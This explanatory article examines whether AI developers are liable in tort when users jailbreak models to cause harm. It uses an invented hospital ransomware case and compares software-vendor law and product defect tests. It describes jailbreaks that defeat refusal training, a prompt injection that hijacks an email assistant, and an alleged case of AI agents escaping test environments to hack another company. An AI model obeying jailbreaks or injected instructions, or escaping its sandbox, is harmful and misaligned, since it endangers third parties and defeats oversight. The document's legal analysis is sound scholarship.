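# Developer liability when jailbreaks of AI models enable misuse

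## What a jailbreak is and how a liability claim works

Developer liability for jailbreaks is the question of whether a company that trains an AI model should pay compensation when a user gets past the model's safeguards and uses its help to harm other people. These models are general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, and some users defeat that training. The victims can sue the user, but the user may be abroad, in prison or penniless, while the developer is usually a large company. Whether the developer is liable depends mainly on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injury. American courts have only begun to hear tort suits over general-purpose models, and legislatures are writing their own rules.

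### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Developers usually combine several. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article by Ramakrishnan, describes the main ones. Once a model can write and reason, the developer trains it further on examples of good and bad responses so that it learns to refuse. The developer can also add filters outside the model that screen what users type and what the model answers. Software and staff can watch accounts for suspicious patterns, and the developer can suspend a user or require proof of identity before unlocking a sensitive ability. When Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it diverted queries on some risky topics to a less capable model.

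Most of this works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Users of a closed model send requests through a website or programming interface and receive answers, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A person with modest technical skill can then alter their copy until it no longer refuses, and the developer has no account to suspend and cannot recall the copy.

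A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Some jailbreaks work on only one question or type of task, while a universal jailbreak works on most dangerous requests in a domain such as hacking or biology. Finding a jailbreak may take an expert many hours, but anyone can copy it once the expert has posted it, so the skill of the person who does the harm is weak evidence of how strong the safeguards were. No developer has a complete defense against jailbreaks. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that the best-protected models took longer and more sophisticated attacks to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. Its testers had still found weaknesses in every system they tried, as Ramakrishnan notes.

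A jailbreak led to Fable 5's withdrawal three days after its public release. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic disputed how much the finding mattered, calling it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

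Anthropic then trained a new filter, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often than before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. A court that asks whether a developer should have had stronger safeguards must also ask how much they would have hindered everyone else. The government could act on a demonstration by researchers, but a tort suit would have required an injured person.

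### What does not count as a jailbreak

In a prompt injection, a third party hijacks the model against its own user. For example, an assistant that reads someone's email might open a message planted by a stranger and forward the user's private files as a result. Sources differ on whether jailbreaks count as prompt injection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of attacks called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The current edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) has categories that include direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection and "misuse violations", according to a summary by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The previous edition classified jailbreaks as direct prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison called a misclassification in a January 2024 blog post, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The distinction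 is worth keeping for liability because the victim of a prompt injection is often the developer's own customer, who has a contract with the company and did nothing wrong, while in a jailbreak the customer is the wrongdoer and the victim is usually a stranger to the developer.

A model can also cause harm that no user asked for. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups allege that hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of their test environments at OpenAI in July 2026, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. California has also sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general says the attack on the AI company Hugging Face was "entirely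 foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. These suits are simpler than a jailbreak case in one respect, because no criminal used the model to cause the harm. Ramakrishnan would simplify them further by letting a plaintiff reach a jury without other proof of carelessness if the model did something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. A malfunction is much less obvious when a determined user has worked to defeat the model.

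Finally, a model may have no safeguard against the request. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology queries Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, because the filter was stopping too much legitimate work, but kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. A user may now get an answer just by asking a question the old filter would have blocked. If harm followed, the complaint would be that Anthropic should have kept blocking such questions. A November 2026 lawsuit may raise a similar issue. It alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then produced a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. If she got the plan just by asking, she needed no jailbreak, and the dispute is over why no safeguard stopped the answer.

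### The four elements of a claim

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm for which courts grant a remedy, usually money. In the United States, tort law is largely state law, and judges made most of it case by case, so courts in two states may treat the same model differently. To win a claim for negligence, the tort of carelessness, a plaintiff must ordinarily prove duty, breach, cause and damage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

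Duty means that the defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care, which does not require a contract. Motorists, for example, owe reasonable care to pedestrians. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of physical harm or property damage, which can include people who have never used its products. However, judges sometimes rule that a whole class of defendants has no duty, which ends the case before a jury hears it. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have valid driver's licenses, even though some buyers will predictably drive badly.

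Breach means that the defendant took less care than it owed. To decide this, courts look at industry practice, expert opinion and safety statutes. A company that ignored a common industry precaution will have trouble showing that it was careful.

The plaintiff must then show that the breach was both the but-for cause and the proximate cause of the injury. But-for cause means the injury would not have happened without the breach. Proximate cause means the connection is direct enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible, which typically limits responsibility to injuries the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. When the injury results from a criminal's decision to do harm, proximate cause is the harder of the two to prove.

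Bodily injury and property damage satisfy the damage element. Courts are more reluctant to compensate a plaintiff who has lost only revenue. A plaintiff who proves all four elements can recover compensatory damages, which aim to make up for the loss, and in egregious cases punitive damages.

### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under negligence, a developer must pay for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. If it took reasonable care, it owes nothing, however severe the harm. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

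Under strict liability, a defendant who caused harm pays for it even if it took every sensible precaution. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they rarely add to it. As van der Merwe and his co-authors note, courts also tend not to apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's hands. Ramakrishnan objects to a general rule of strict liability for misuse, using the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Strict liability would make the developer pay for that loss. He argues that developers would respond by making their models refuse useful requests, since they would bear all of the harm from an answer but collect only part of the benefit. Defenders of strict liability reply that governments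 can subsidize the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block any particular risky answer.

Under product liability rules, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused an injury, but need not show that the seller was careless. A plaintiff can generally sue anyone in the chain of sale, from manufacturer to retailer, even one who did not know of the defect, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Van der Merwe and his co-authors call these rules a mixture, although people often describe them as strict. The tests for a design defect (a fault in the product's plan, which every copy shares) can come close to testing whether the seller was careful. These rules apply only to products, and according to Ramakrishnan,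 no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. If a model is a service, the plaintiff must prove negligence instead.

### The hospital case

An invented case makes it easier to compare these rules. A user with no technical skill finds a publicly posted jailbreak and uses it to get a closed model to help him write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. He attacks a hospital with it. The hospital has to shut down, and a patient is injured because treatment comes too late. The user cannot pay for the harm, so the patient and the hospital sue the developer.

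The patient has the easier claim on damage because the injury is bodily. The hospital has lost revenue, which courts may decline to compensate by itself, so it would probably argue that the attack damaged its computers and data. Both plaintiffs must also deal with the user's crime. According to van der Merwe and his co-authors, courts now tend to hold that misuse by a third party defeats the claim if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and AI companies have publicly acknowledged the risk of serious misuse. Their article also describes a similar case, in which a company releases a model without reasonably effective safeguards and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that he could not otherwise have built. They think it plausible that existing law makes that company liable. The developer in the hospital case did install safeguards, so the plaintiffs must argue that those safeguards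 were not good enough.

How strong that argument is depends on facts that the basic story leaves open. Four variants fill them in:

- Variant A: the developer had known of the jailbreak for six weeks when the user applied it.
- Variant B: the jailbreak was new, and the expert who found and posted it had needed forty hours to do so.
- Variant C: a free model, open to anyone, would have given the user the same help.
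- Variant D: the model was open-weight, and the user ran a copy from which someone had stripped the safeguards.

Variants A and B bear mostly on breach, because they change what the developer could have known and done. Variant C bears on but-for cause, because the hospital might have shut down even if the developer's model had refused. In variant D, the user needs no jailbreak in the strict sense, and the plaintiffs would have to challenge the decision to release the weights.

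Courts and legislatures could give the patient and the hospital any of four answers. The first is that the developer owes nothing. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach to specific applications and not to the underlying models, while Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption for misuse "doctrinally and normatively indefensible". The second is liability for fault, under which the six weeks in variant A could decide the case and the forty hours in variant B would help the developer. The third is strict liability, which would make the developer pay in both variants if the plaintiffs proved cause. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says he expects courts not to impose strict liability under current law so long as they see AI as socially useful. The fourth is a liability shield,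 a statute that protects developers from some lawsuits if they meet a safety standard. Without such a statute, courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to escape liability, and van der Merwe and his co-authors advise legislatures to be careful about changing that.

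## Why software vendors have rarely paid for insecure software

Software vendors have faced lawsuits like the hospital's for decades, and they have usually owed nothing. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes their position as near-immunity, in which a company almost never has to compensate anyone when its bad code causes only financial loss.

A bug is an error that makes a program behave in a way its developer did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit to read, alter or block access to data. A patch is an update that fixes a vulnerability. The distinction between bugs and vulnerabilities is blurry because some bugs become vulnerabilities only when somebody works out how to exploit them.

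### License terms

People who install a program usually have to accept a license first. Vendors use the license to disclaim implied warranties (promises of quality that the law would otherwise add to a sale), rule out tort claims or cap damages. Musser reports that courts routinely enforce these terms, even against customers who had no chance to bargain over them. A vendor that expressly promised secure software could face a claim for breach of contract, but few vendors make that promise. Musser quotes Scott's *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software* (2008), which found no reported decision that unequivocally held a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

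Delta Air Lines is now testing in court how much such terms protect a vendor. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled more than eight million Windows computers. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights, put its losses at over $500 million and sued. Its 2022 contract with CrowdStrike capped liability and excluded indirect and consequential damages. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, meaning carelessness well beyond the ordinary kind, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She also let Delta pursue a computer trespass claim, because the airline said it had opted out of automatic updates. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any award to single-digit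 millions of dollars.

A license binds only the people who agreed to it. Delta's stranded passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and some of them sued too. They lost in June 2025 because a federal airline deregulation statute overrides their state-law claims, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). Three Fifth Circuit judges upheld that result without giving reasons in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026). The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Chiem's *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (2026). Since the trial judge relied on airline law, the case is poor evidence of what software vendors owe to people who have no contract with them.

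### Purely financial loss

The economic loss rule generally bars a negligence suit over lost money when the plaintiff suffered no related physical injury or property damage. Judges justify the rule differently depending on whether the parties have a contract. When the parties are strangers, judges worry that one careless act could cost so many businesses so much that it would bankrupt even a rich defendant. When the parties have a contract, judges want them to decide in advance who bears the loss. The Supreme Court relied on the contract argument in *East River* (1986), a dispute over faulty ship turbines, when it left repair costs and lost profits to contract law.

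Most standalone software can cause only financial loss, so the rule shields its developers from nearly every tort suit. In *Smith v. Intel* (2024), customers complained that Intel's patch for a vulnerability in its processors slowed them by up to 50%. A federal judge in California dismissed the negligence claims, reasoning that any damage to the computers was not separate from damage to the processors inside them. In Delta's suit against CrowdStrike, a Georgia judge rejected Delta's general arguments against the rule and wrote that two "successful, sophisticated business entities" could have contracted around it, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*.

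States apply the rule unevenly. In 2014, a federal court hearing claims over hackers' theft of customer data from the retailer Target reviewed the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not bar the claims outright in six of them. The rule also does not protect a vendor whose code physically injures someone. Courts have let plaintiffs sue over a heart monitor that malfunctioned and burned a patient's heart, and over a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection.

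In the hospital case, the rule could defeat the hospital's argument that the attack damaged its computers and data, since Musser classes losses from ransomware and deleted data as purely economic. The hospital could answer that its computers, unlike those in the Intel case, were never part of the defendant's product, so damage to them is damage to other property. That argument would be stronger if the ransomware had wrecked machines rather than only locked files.

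### Product or service

Product liability would let plaintiffs recover damages without proving carelessness, but only if software counts as a product. *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs* (Lubin, 2025) surveyed the law of all fifty states and found no consistent answer. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially. Some states also define products as tangible, while others use broader definitions or leave the word undefined. Judges disagree as well, particularly about software embedded in a device and software used over the internet. Lubin contrasts this with a 2024 European Union directive that treats software and AI as products.

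Most people use closed models over the internet, and software delivered that way has been the hardest to classify as a product. In *Quinteros*, a player brought a product liability claim over an online game under Washington State law. According to Bexis (2022), a legal commentator who writes for the defense side, the court rejected the claim because the state's statute covers objects and the game was "software as a service". In litigation over social media and adolescent addiction, however, a federal judge accepted that an intangible thing can be a product if it is distributed and used much like a tangible one. Bexis (2023) objects that this approach departed from all existing state law. A plaintiff with a jailbreak claim could cite the social media ruling, but another judge might not follow it.

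### The criminal in between

A vulnerability usually does no harm until a criminal exploits it, and tort law seldom requires anyone to guard against a stranger's crime. Landlords are an exception. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an appeals court held a landlord liable for an assault on a tenant in a common area of an apartment building where the landlord had stopped employing a doorman. The judges stressed that the landlord knew of a series of earlier assaults in the common areas and that only the landlord could take precautions there.

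Manufacturers have fared better. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), another appeals court held that fertilizer makers had no duty to design their product so that terrorists could not turn it into a bomb, because a manufacturer need not design against injuries from a product that third parties have substantially altered.

A software vendor resembles the landlord in some respects. Often nobody else can fix its code, and customers trust it with valuable data. Several judges have recently let data breach claims against vendors go forward:

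- In October 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that people whose data had leaked through Accellion's file transfer software had plausibly alleged that the company owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions (2024).
- In July 2025 a judge in Massachusetts allowed negligence claims against Progress Software, whose file transfer program MOVEit ran on customers' own premises, reports Cohen Milstein, a law firm that helps lead the case for the plaintiffs.
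- In October 2025 a judge in Montana did the same for Los Angeles parents and students suing the cloud company Snowflake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025).

These rulings suggest that a hacker's crime is no longer automatic grounds for dismissing a claim against a vendor, even when the plaintiff never bought anything from the vendor. They do not establish that any vendor was careless, because at this stage a judge decides only whether the claim could succeed if the alleged facts were true.

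### The case for making vendors pay

In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security Is Hard*, the security engineer Ross Anderson argued that systems often fail because the people who could protect them do not bear the losses when they fail. For example, when a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to show that the customer was wrong, whereas in Britain the burden of proof fell on the customer. British banks became careless and suffered more fraud, even though they spent more on security. Anderson saw similar incentives in software. Buyers cannot easily tell a secure program from an insecure one, so they will not pay extra for security, and a vendor that ships early can capture the market before a more careful rival arrives.

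Bruce Schneier, another security expert, argued for vendor liability in a 2004 essay, *Computer Security and Liability*. He thought vendors would improve their software only once insecurity cost them money. He wanted them to pay part of the cost, since the attacker and the owner of the network also bear some responsibility, but he objected that the owner was paying all of it.

Public enforcement has done little to make software vendors pay for the harm caused by insecure software. The Federal Trade Commission has penalized companies for poor security, but Musser points out that these actions do not compensate the people who were hurt.

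In 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to draft a national strategy, proposed that companies assembling final products should be liable for attacks on "known and unpatched vulnerabilities". The Biden administration went further in its March 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, calling for legislation that would make vendors liable for insecure products and stop those with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. Vendors that followed secure practices would get a safe harbor. The strategy revived the debate but didn't settle what form liability should take. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) explains that "liability" can mean lawsuits by victims or enforcement by a regulator.

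Congress passed no such law under Biden, and Musser found the legal position largely unchanged as of November 2025. The Trump administration's own strategy, published in March 2026, departs from the 2023 plan to shift liability toward developers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), counts the new approach to regulation among the clearest breaks with Biden's strategy. The administration does promise to "address liability", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, but in a sentence about reducing compliance burdens. Businesses had been lobbying for lighter rules, so the administration probably means to reduce their exposure to liability.

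### Objections and replies

No large program is free of bugs. Developers cannot test every configuration in which customers will run their code, and vulnerabilities often go unnoticed for years, so a vulnerability is weak evidence that the vendor was careless. Most supporters of liability accept this and would make vendors pay only for unreasonable practices or for flaws they knew about and did not fix.

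A careless vendor might owe a ruinous amount, because every copy of a program has the same flaw and thousands of companies can suffer on the same day. In his law review note *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, Musser (2025) argues that reformers have worked hard on what should trigger liability and much less on what happens afterward. He compares the CrowdStrike outage with NotPetya, a 2017 attack in which Russian-backed hackers slipped malware into Ukrainian accounting software. Each caused about $10 billion in losses. The accounting software vendor could probably not have kept such capable hackers out, while CrowdStrike could have tried its update on a few customers first. Yet most reform proposals would expose the accounting software vendor to liability and not CrowdStrike, because they cover only vulnerabilities that someone exploits. Musser would instead hold developers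 to a malpractice standard, like the one for lawyers, making them liable for any careless error but only to customers and others in a close contractual relationship with them.

Vendors can also blame users who fail to install patches. Tort law already accounts for this through comparative fault, which reduces a plaintiff's award by the plaintiff's share of the blame. CrowdStrike, for instance, attributes Delta's slow recovery partly to the airline's outdated systems. But users who delay patching are not necessarily careless. Intel's patch slowed its customers' machines, and installing patches takes work. One federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with a vulnerability that researchers found in 2021 in Log4j, a free logging tool that most cloud servers used.

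Log4j also illustrates the worry about open-source developers, who give their code away and often could not afford a lawsuit. The 2020 and 2023 proposals both placed responsibility on the company that builds free code into a commercial product. Neither would protect small companies that sell their own software. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, warns in SC Media's *Software liability* that opportunists could use a badly designed regime against good and bad companies alike. If the standard of care varied with risk, a small firm whose program protects nothing valuable would have to do less, but the firm would also find it harder to know beforehand whether it had done enough.

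### How a jailbreak differs from a software vulnerability

Exploiting a software vulnerability and jailbreaking a model both involve giving a system an input that its maker failed to handle safely. The table compares a typical vulnerability in installed software with a jailbreak of a closed model.

| | Software vulnerability | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers the harm? | Usually the vendor's customer, or people whose data the customer holds | Usually a stranger to the developer; the customer is the wrongdoer |
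| Does a patch end the problem? | Usually, for that flaw, once customers install it | It may block the known technique, but others can remain |
| Can engineers locate the flaw in code? | Usually | No; the behavior comes from the model's weights |
| Who controls the running system? | Often the customer | The developer |
| Did the victim accept a contract? | The customer did; people whose data leaked often did not | Usually not |

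License disclaimers have protected software vendors well, but they are of little use to an AI developer here because the patient, unlike the man who wrote the ransomware, never accepted the developer's terms. The developer might try to hold the hospital to those terms, but only if the hospital happened to use the same developer's models. The economic loss rule applies to jailbreaks much as it does to hacks. Musser's reform would make the contract matter again by letting only customers and near-customers recover financial losses, so the hospital could not recover its lost revenue.

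The argument about users who fail to patch mostly doesn't apply to closed models, because the developer can change a filter for everyone at once, as Anthropic did before it brought back Fable 5. So in variant A of the hospital case, the developer could not blame its customers for the six weeks that the jailbreak kept working. The argument does apply to open-weight models. A developer can publish a safer version, but a user who wants dangerous help has every reason to keep the old one, whereas a software customer at least wants the patch to work.

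Patching a model is also less exact than patching ordinary software. With ordinary software, an engineer can often rewrite the faulty lines, and a plaintiff can point to them and ask why the vendor left them in. No line of code makes a model help with ransomware, so the developer has to retrain the model or add a filter, then test whether the jailbreak still works and how many harmless requests the change blocks. A plaintiff likewise has to argue about the model's overall behavior. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) was early to describe this difficulty, in the context of adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. It noted that courts had no industry standard for telling negligent development from responsible development.

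Even the word "vulnerability" may not fit jailbreaks. It normally means a flaw that lets an attacker get around a formal security barrier, such as a password check. Musser doubts that it covers tape on a stop sign that fools a self-driving car. A jailbreak fits better because it defeats a safeguard, but a model's trained tendency to refuse is much less definite than a password check. Courts could end up arguing over whether a statute modeled on the Solarium proposal covers jailbreaks.

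Another difference is that a hacker attacks the vendor's product, while a jailbreak user is the developer's customer and uses the product as a tool. In that respect the developer is more like the fertilizer maker than the landlord. But the fertilizer maker could not watch what buyers did at home, while the developer of a closed model runs it for the user and can monitor the account. The bombers also altered the fertilizer, whereas someone who only types requests does not alter the model. The part of *Arcadian* about alteration fits variant D better, in which someone stripped the safeguards from a downloaded copy.

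Anderson's point about incentives applies more strongly to jailbreaks than to software. A company that suffers from insecure software can at least switch vendors, but the patient buys nothing from the AI developer and so cannot do the same. The Solarium proposal's weakness would also carry over to jailbreaks, because a company that pays only for flaws it knew about has a reason not to look for them. Ramakrishnan similarly warns that the threat of tort suits may discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks that the public relies on them to find.

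## Whether a jailbreak vulnerability is a product defect

In a product liability suit over the hospital attack, the alleged defect would be that a user could jailbreak the model. Before a jury could consider that claim, a judge would have to accept that the model is a product and that neither internet law nor constitutional protection of speech bars the suit.

### Whether a model is a product

The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose bots play fictional characters, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The company argued that it provides a service and that product liability does not cover ideas. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward.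 Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

Conway contrasted two earlier cases, as Rinkerman explains in *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026). A Florida judge had treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone whom a Lyft driver hit. A Connecticut judge had refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat as a product because the plaintiff blamed the game's content for a stabbing. In the hospital case, the developer would argue that ransomware is content, while the patient would respond that her complaint is about the filter that let it through. Her argument only narrowly fits Conway's distinction, because the only way to judge a filter is by the content it passes.

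*Garcia* is a weak precedent because one trial judge decided it under Florida law, assuming the alleged facts were true, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether she held that such chatbots are products. Ramakrishnan reads the order that way, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as still open when the case settled.

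Courts still disagree about whether other software is a product. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge held that social media platforms are services because they are intangible, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The judge also thought the tests for defective design were unworkable because everyone uses social media differently, an objection that applies at least as well to general-purpose models. SCOCAblog replies that the company still ships the same design to every user. In *Neville v. Snap*, another California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the claims proceed. Plaintiffs who lose on this point can still win on negligence. The *K.G.M.* jury never heard the product liability claims, but in March 2026 it found Meta and YouTube negligent.

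Courts are now hearing similar disputes over ChatGPT. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT harmed users psychologically, according to the National Law Review. A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the hospital case because the victims, like the patient, were strangers to the developer. The plaintiff, Vandana Joshi, whose husband was one of the two people killed, says the gunman planned the attack with ChatGPT's help. She argues that ChatGPT is a product and that OpenAI describes it as one, Rinkerman reports. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for criminal use of factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

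Joshi's claim does not rest on a jailbreak. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends OpenAI by arguing that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral information in answer to questions that did not reveal an intent to kill. The developer in the hospital case would find that harder to argue because it had trained its model to refuse the help the user obtained.

### Section 230 and free speech

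Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a person defamed in a forum post usually cannot sue the forum. The protection does not cover information that the company itself is responsible for creating, even in part. According to Rinkerman, Joshi anticipates this defense in the complaint by arguing that OpenAI creates ChatGPT's answers. The developer in the hospital case could argue that the user's input drew out the ransomware, but the user typed only requests and the model wrote the program, so the developer probably at least partly created it. The website that hosted the jailbreak has a much stronger claim to Section 230 protection, because it only displayed what the expert posted.

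The free speech defense is less settled. In *Garcia*, the company argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what the chatbots write. Judge Conway let the company assert that right for its users, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining how they were alike.

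In a May 2025 post that appears on Libertarian Guide as *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, law professor Jane Bambauer objects that this reasoning would let Florida forbid ChatGPT to criticize the state's governor. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts Conway's skepticism with an earlier Georgia ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*. In the Florida State litigation, Joshi told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI from the suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

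A developer's speech defense is strongest when the model gave facts or opinions to a person who then decided what to do. Ransomware is different because it locks a computer without persuading or informing anyone. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A judge could reason the same way about ransomware used against a hospital. Written advice on how to extort money from hospitals would be a harder case.

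### Which kind of defect a jailbreak could be

American law recognizes three kinds of product defect, which Sharkey (2024) sets out in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the legal website Lawfare:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own blueprint, such as a hairline crack that makes one soda bottle explode.
- A design defect is a danger in the blueprint itself.
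- A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a risk that is not obvious.

The patient would like to prove a manufacturing defect, because the seller is then liable even if it took all reasonable care. She could argue that the developer meant the model to refuse and it didn't do so. But every user of that version gets the same model with the same weakness. There is no sound copy to compare it with, as there is with the bottle, so her complaint is about the design.

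A warning claim fails because warnings prevent harm by changing what people do, and a warning would not have led anyone to prevent the ransomware attack. Telling the extortionist that the model could write ransomware would only have encouraged him, the patient could have done nothing with the information, and the hospital already knew that criminals attack hospitals. Garcia, by contrast, alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway let that claim proceed. Joshi also brings a warning claim, and OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A warning would be more useful to a company that builds its own service on the model, because the company could add safeguards.

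### The consumer expectations test

Courts use two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Restatement (Second) of Torts adopted this test in 1965, when most product cases concerned manufacturing defects. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a ChatGPT user's suicide, rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In that case the consumer and the victim are the same person.

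In the hospital case the consumer is the extortionist, who expected the jailbreak to work, and it did. Ramakrishnan points to *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a maker of the fertilizer used in the bomb. An appeals court rejected their claim, partly because they could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan considers this reasoning perverse because, in his view, the expectations that matter are those of the people the bomb injured.

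A judge could instead ask what honest customers expect. They would probably say that a model should not write ransomware for criminals, but few of them have any view on how many hours of expert effort its safeguards should withstand. The injured patient can sue in California even though she never used the model, because the state has let injured bystanders bring product liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), but she had no particular expectations of the model. European law comes closer to solving this problem, since it refers to the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

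Prompt injection is the easier case because when a stranger hijacks a user's email assistant, the user is both the consumer and the victim. Her expectation is simple. The assistant should follow her instructions, not instructions contained in her emails. She may still struggle to recover damages, because leaked files cause no physical injury and her contract with the developer may limit its liability.

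### The risk-utility test

Most courts now judge designs by some version of the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Restatement (Third) of 1998 also requires plaintiffs to identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer design that the seller could feasibly have used at acceptable cost. Sharkey notes that few states have adopted this stricter version. Plaintiffs have less to prove in California. Under the state's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, they must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The seller then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider five factors, which the parties in the hospital case might argue as follows.

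| Factor | The patient | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the harm could be | Ransomware can close a hospital | Most jailbreaks lead to nothing worse than an embarrassing answer |
| How likely it was | The jailbreak was public and took no skill to use | Very few users attempt extortion |
| Whether a safer design was feasible | A filter could have blocked the posted jailbreak | Another jailbreak would have worked |
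| What the safer design would cost | Little, compared with training the model | Every request would need another check |
| What disadvantages it would have | Few honest users need ransomware | Security staff would lose help with legitimate work |

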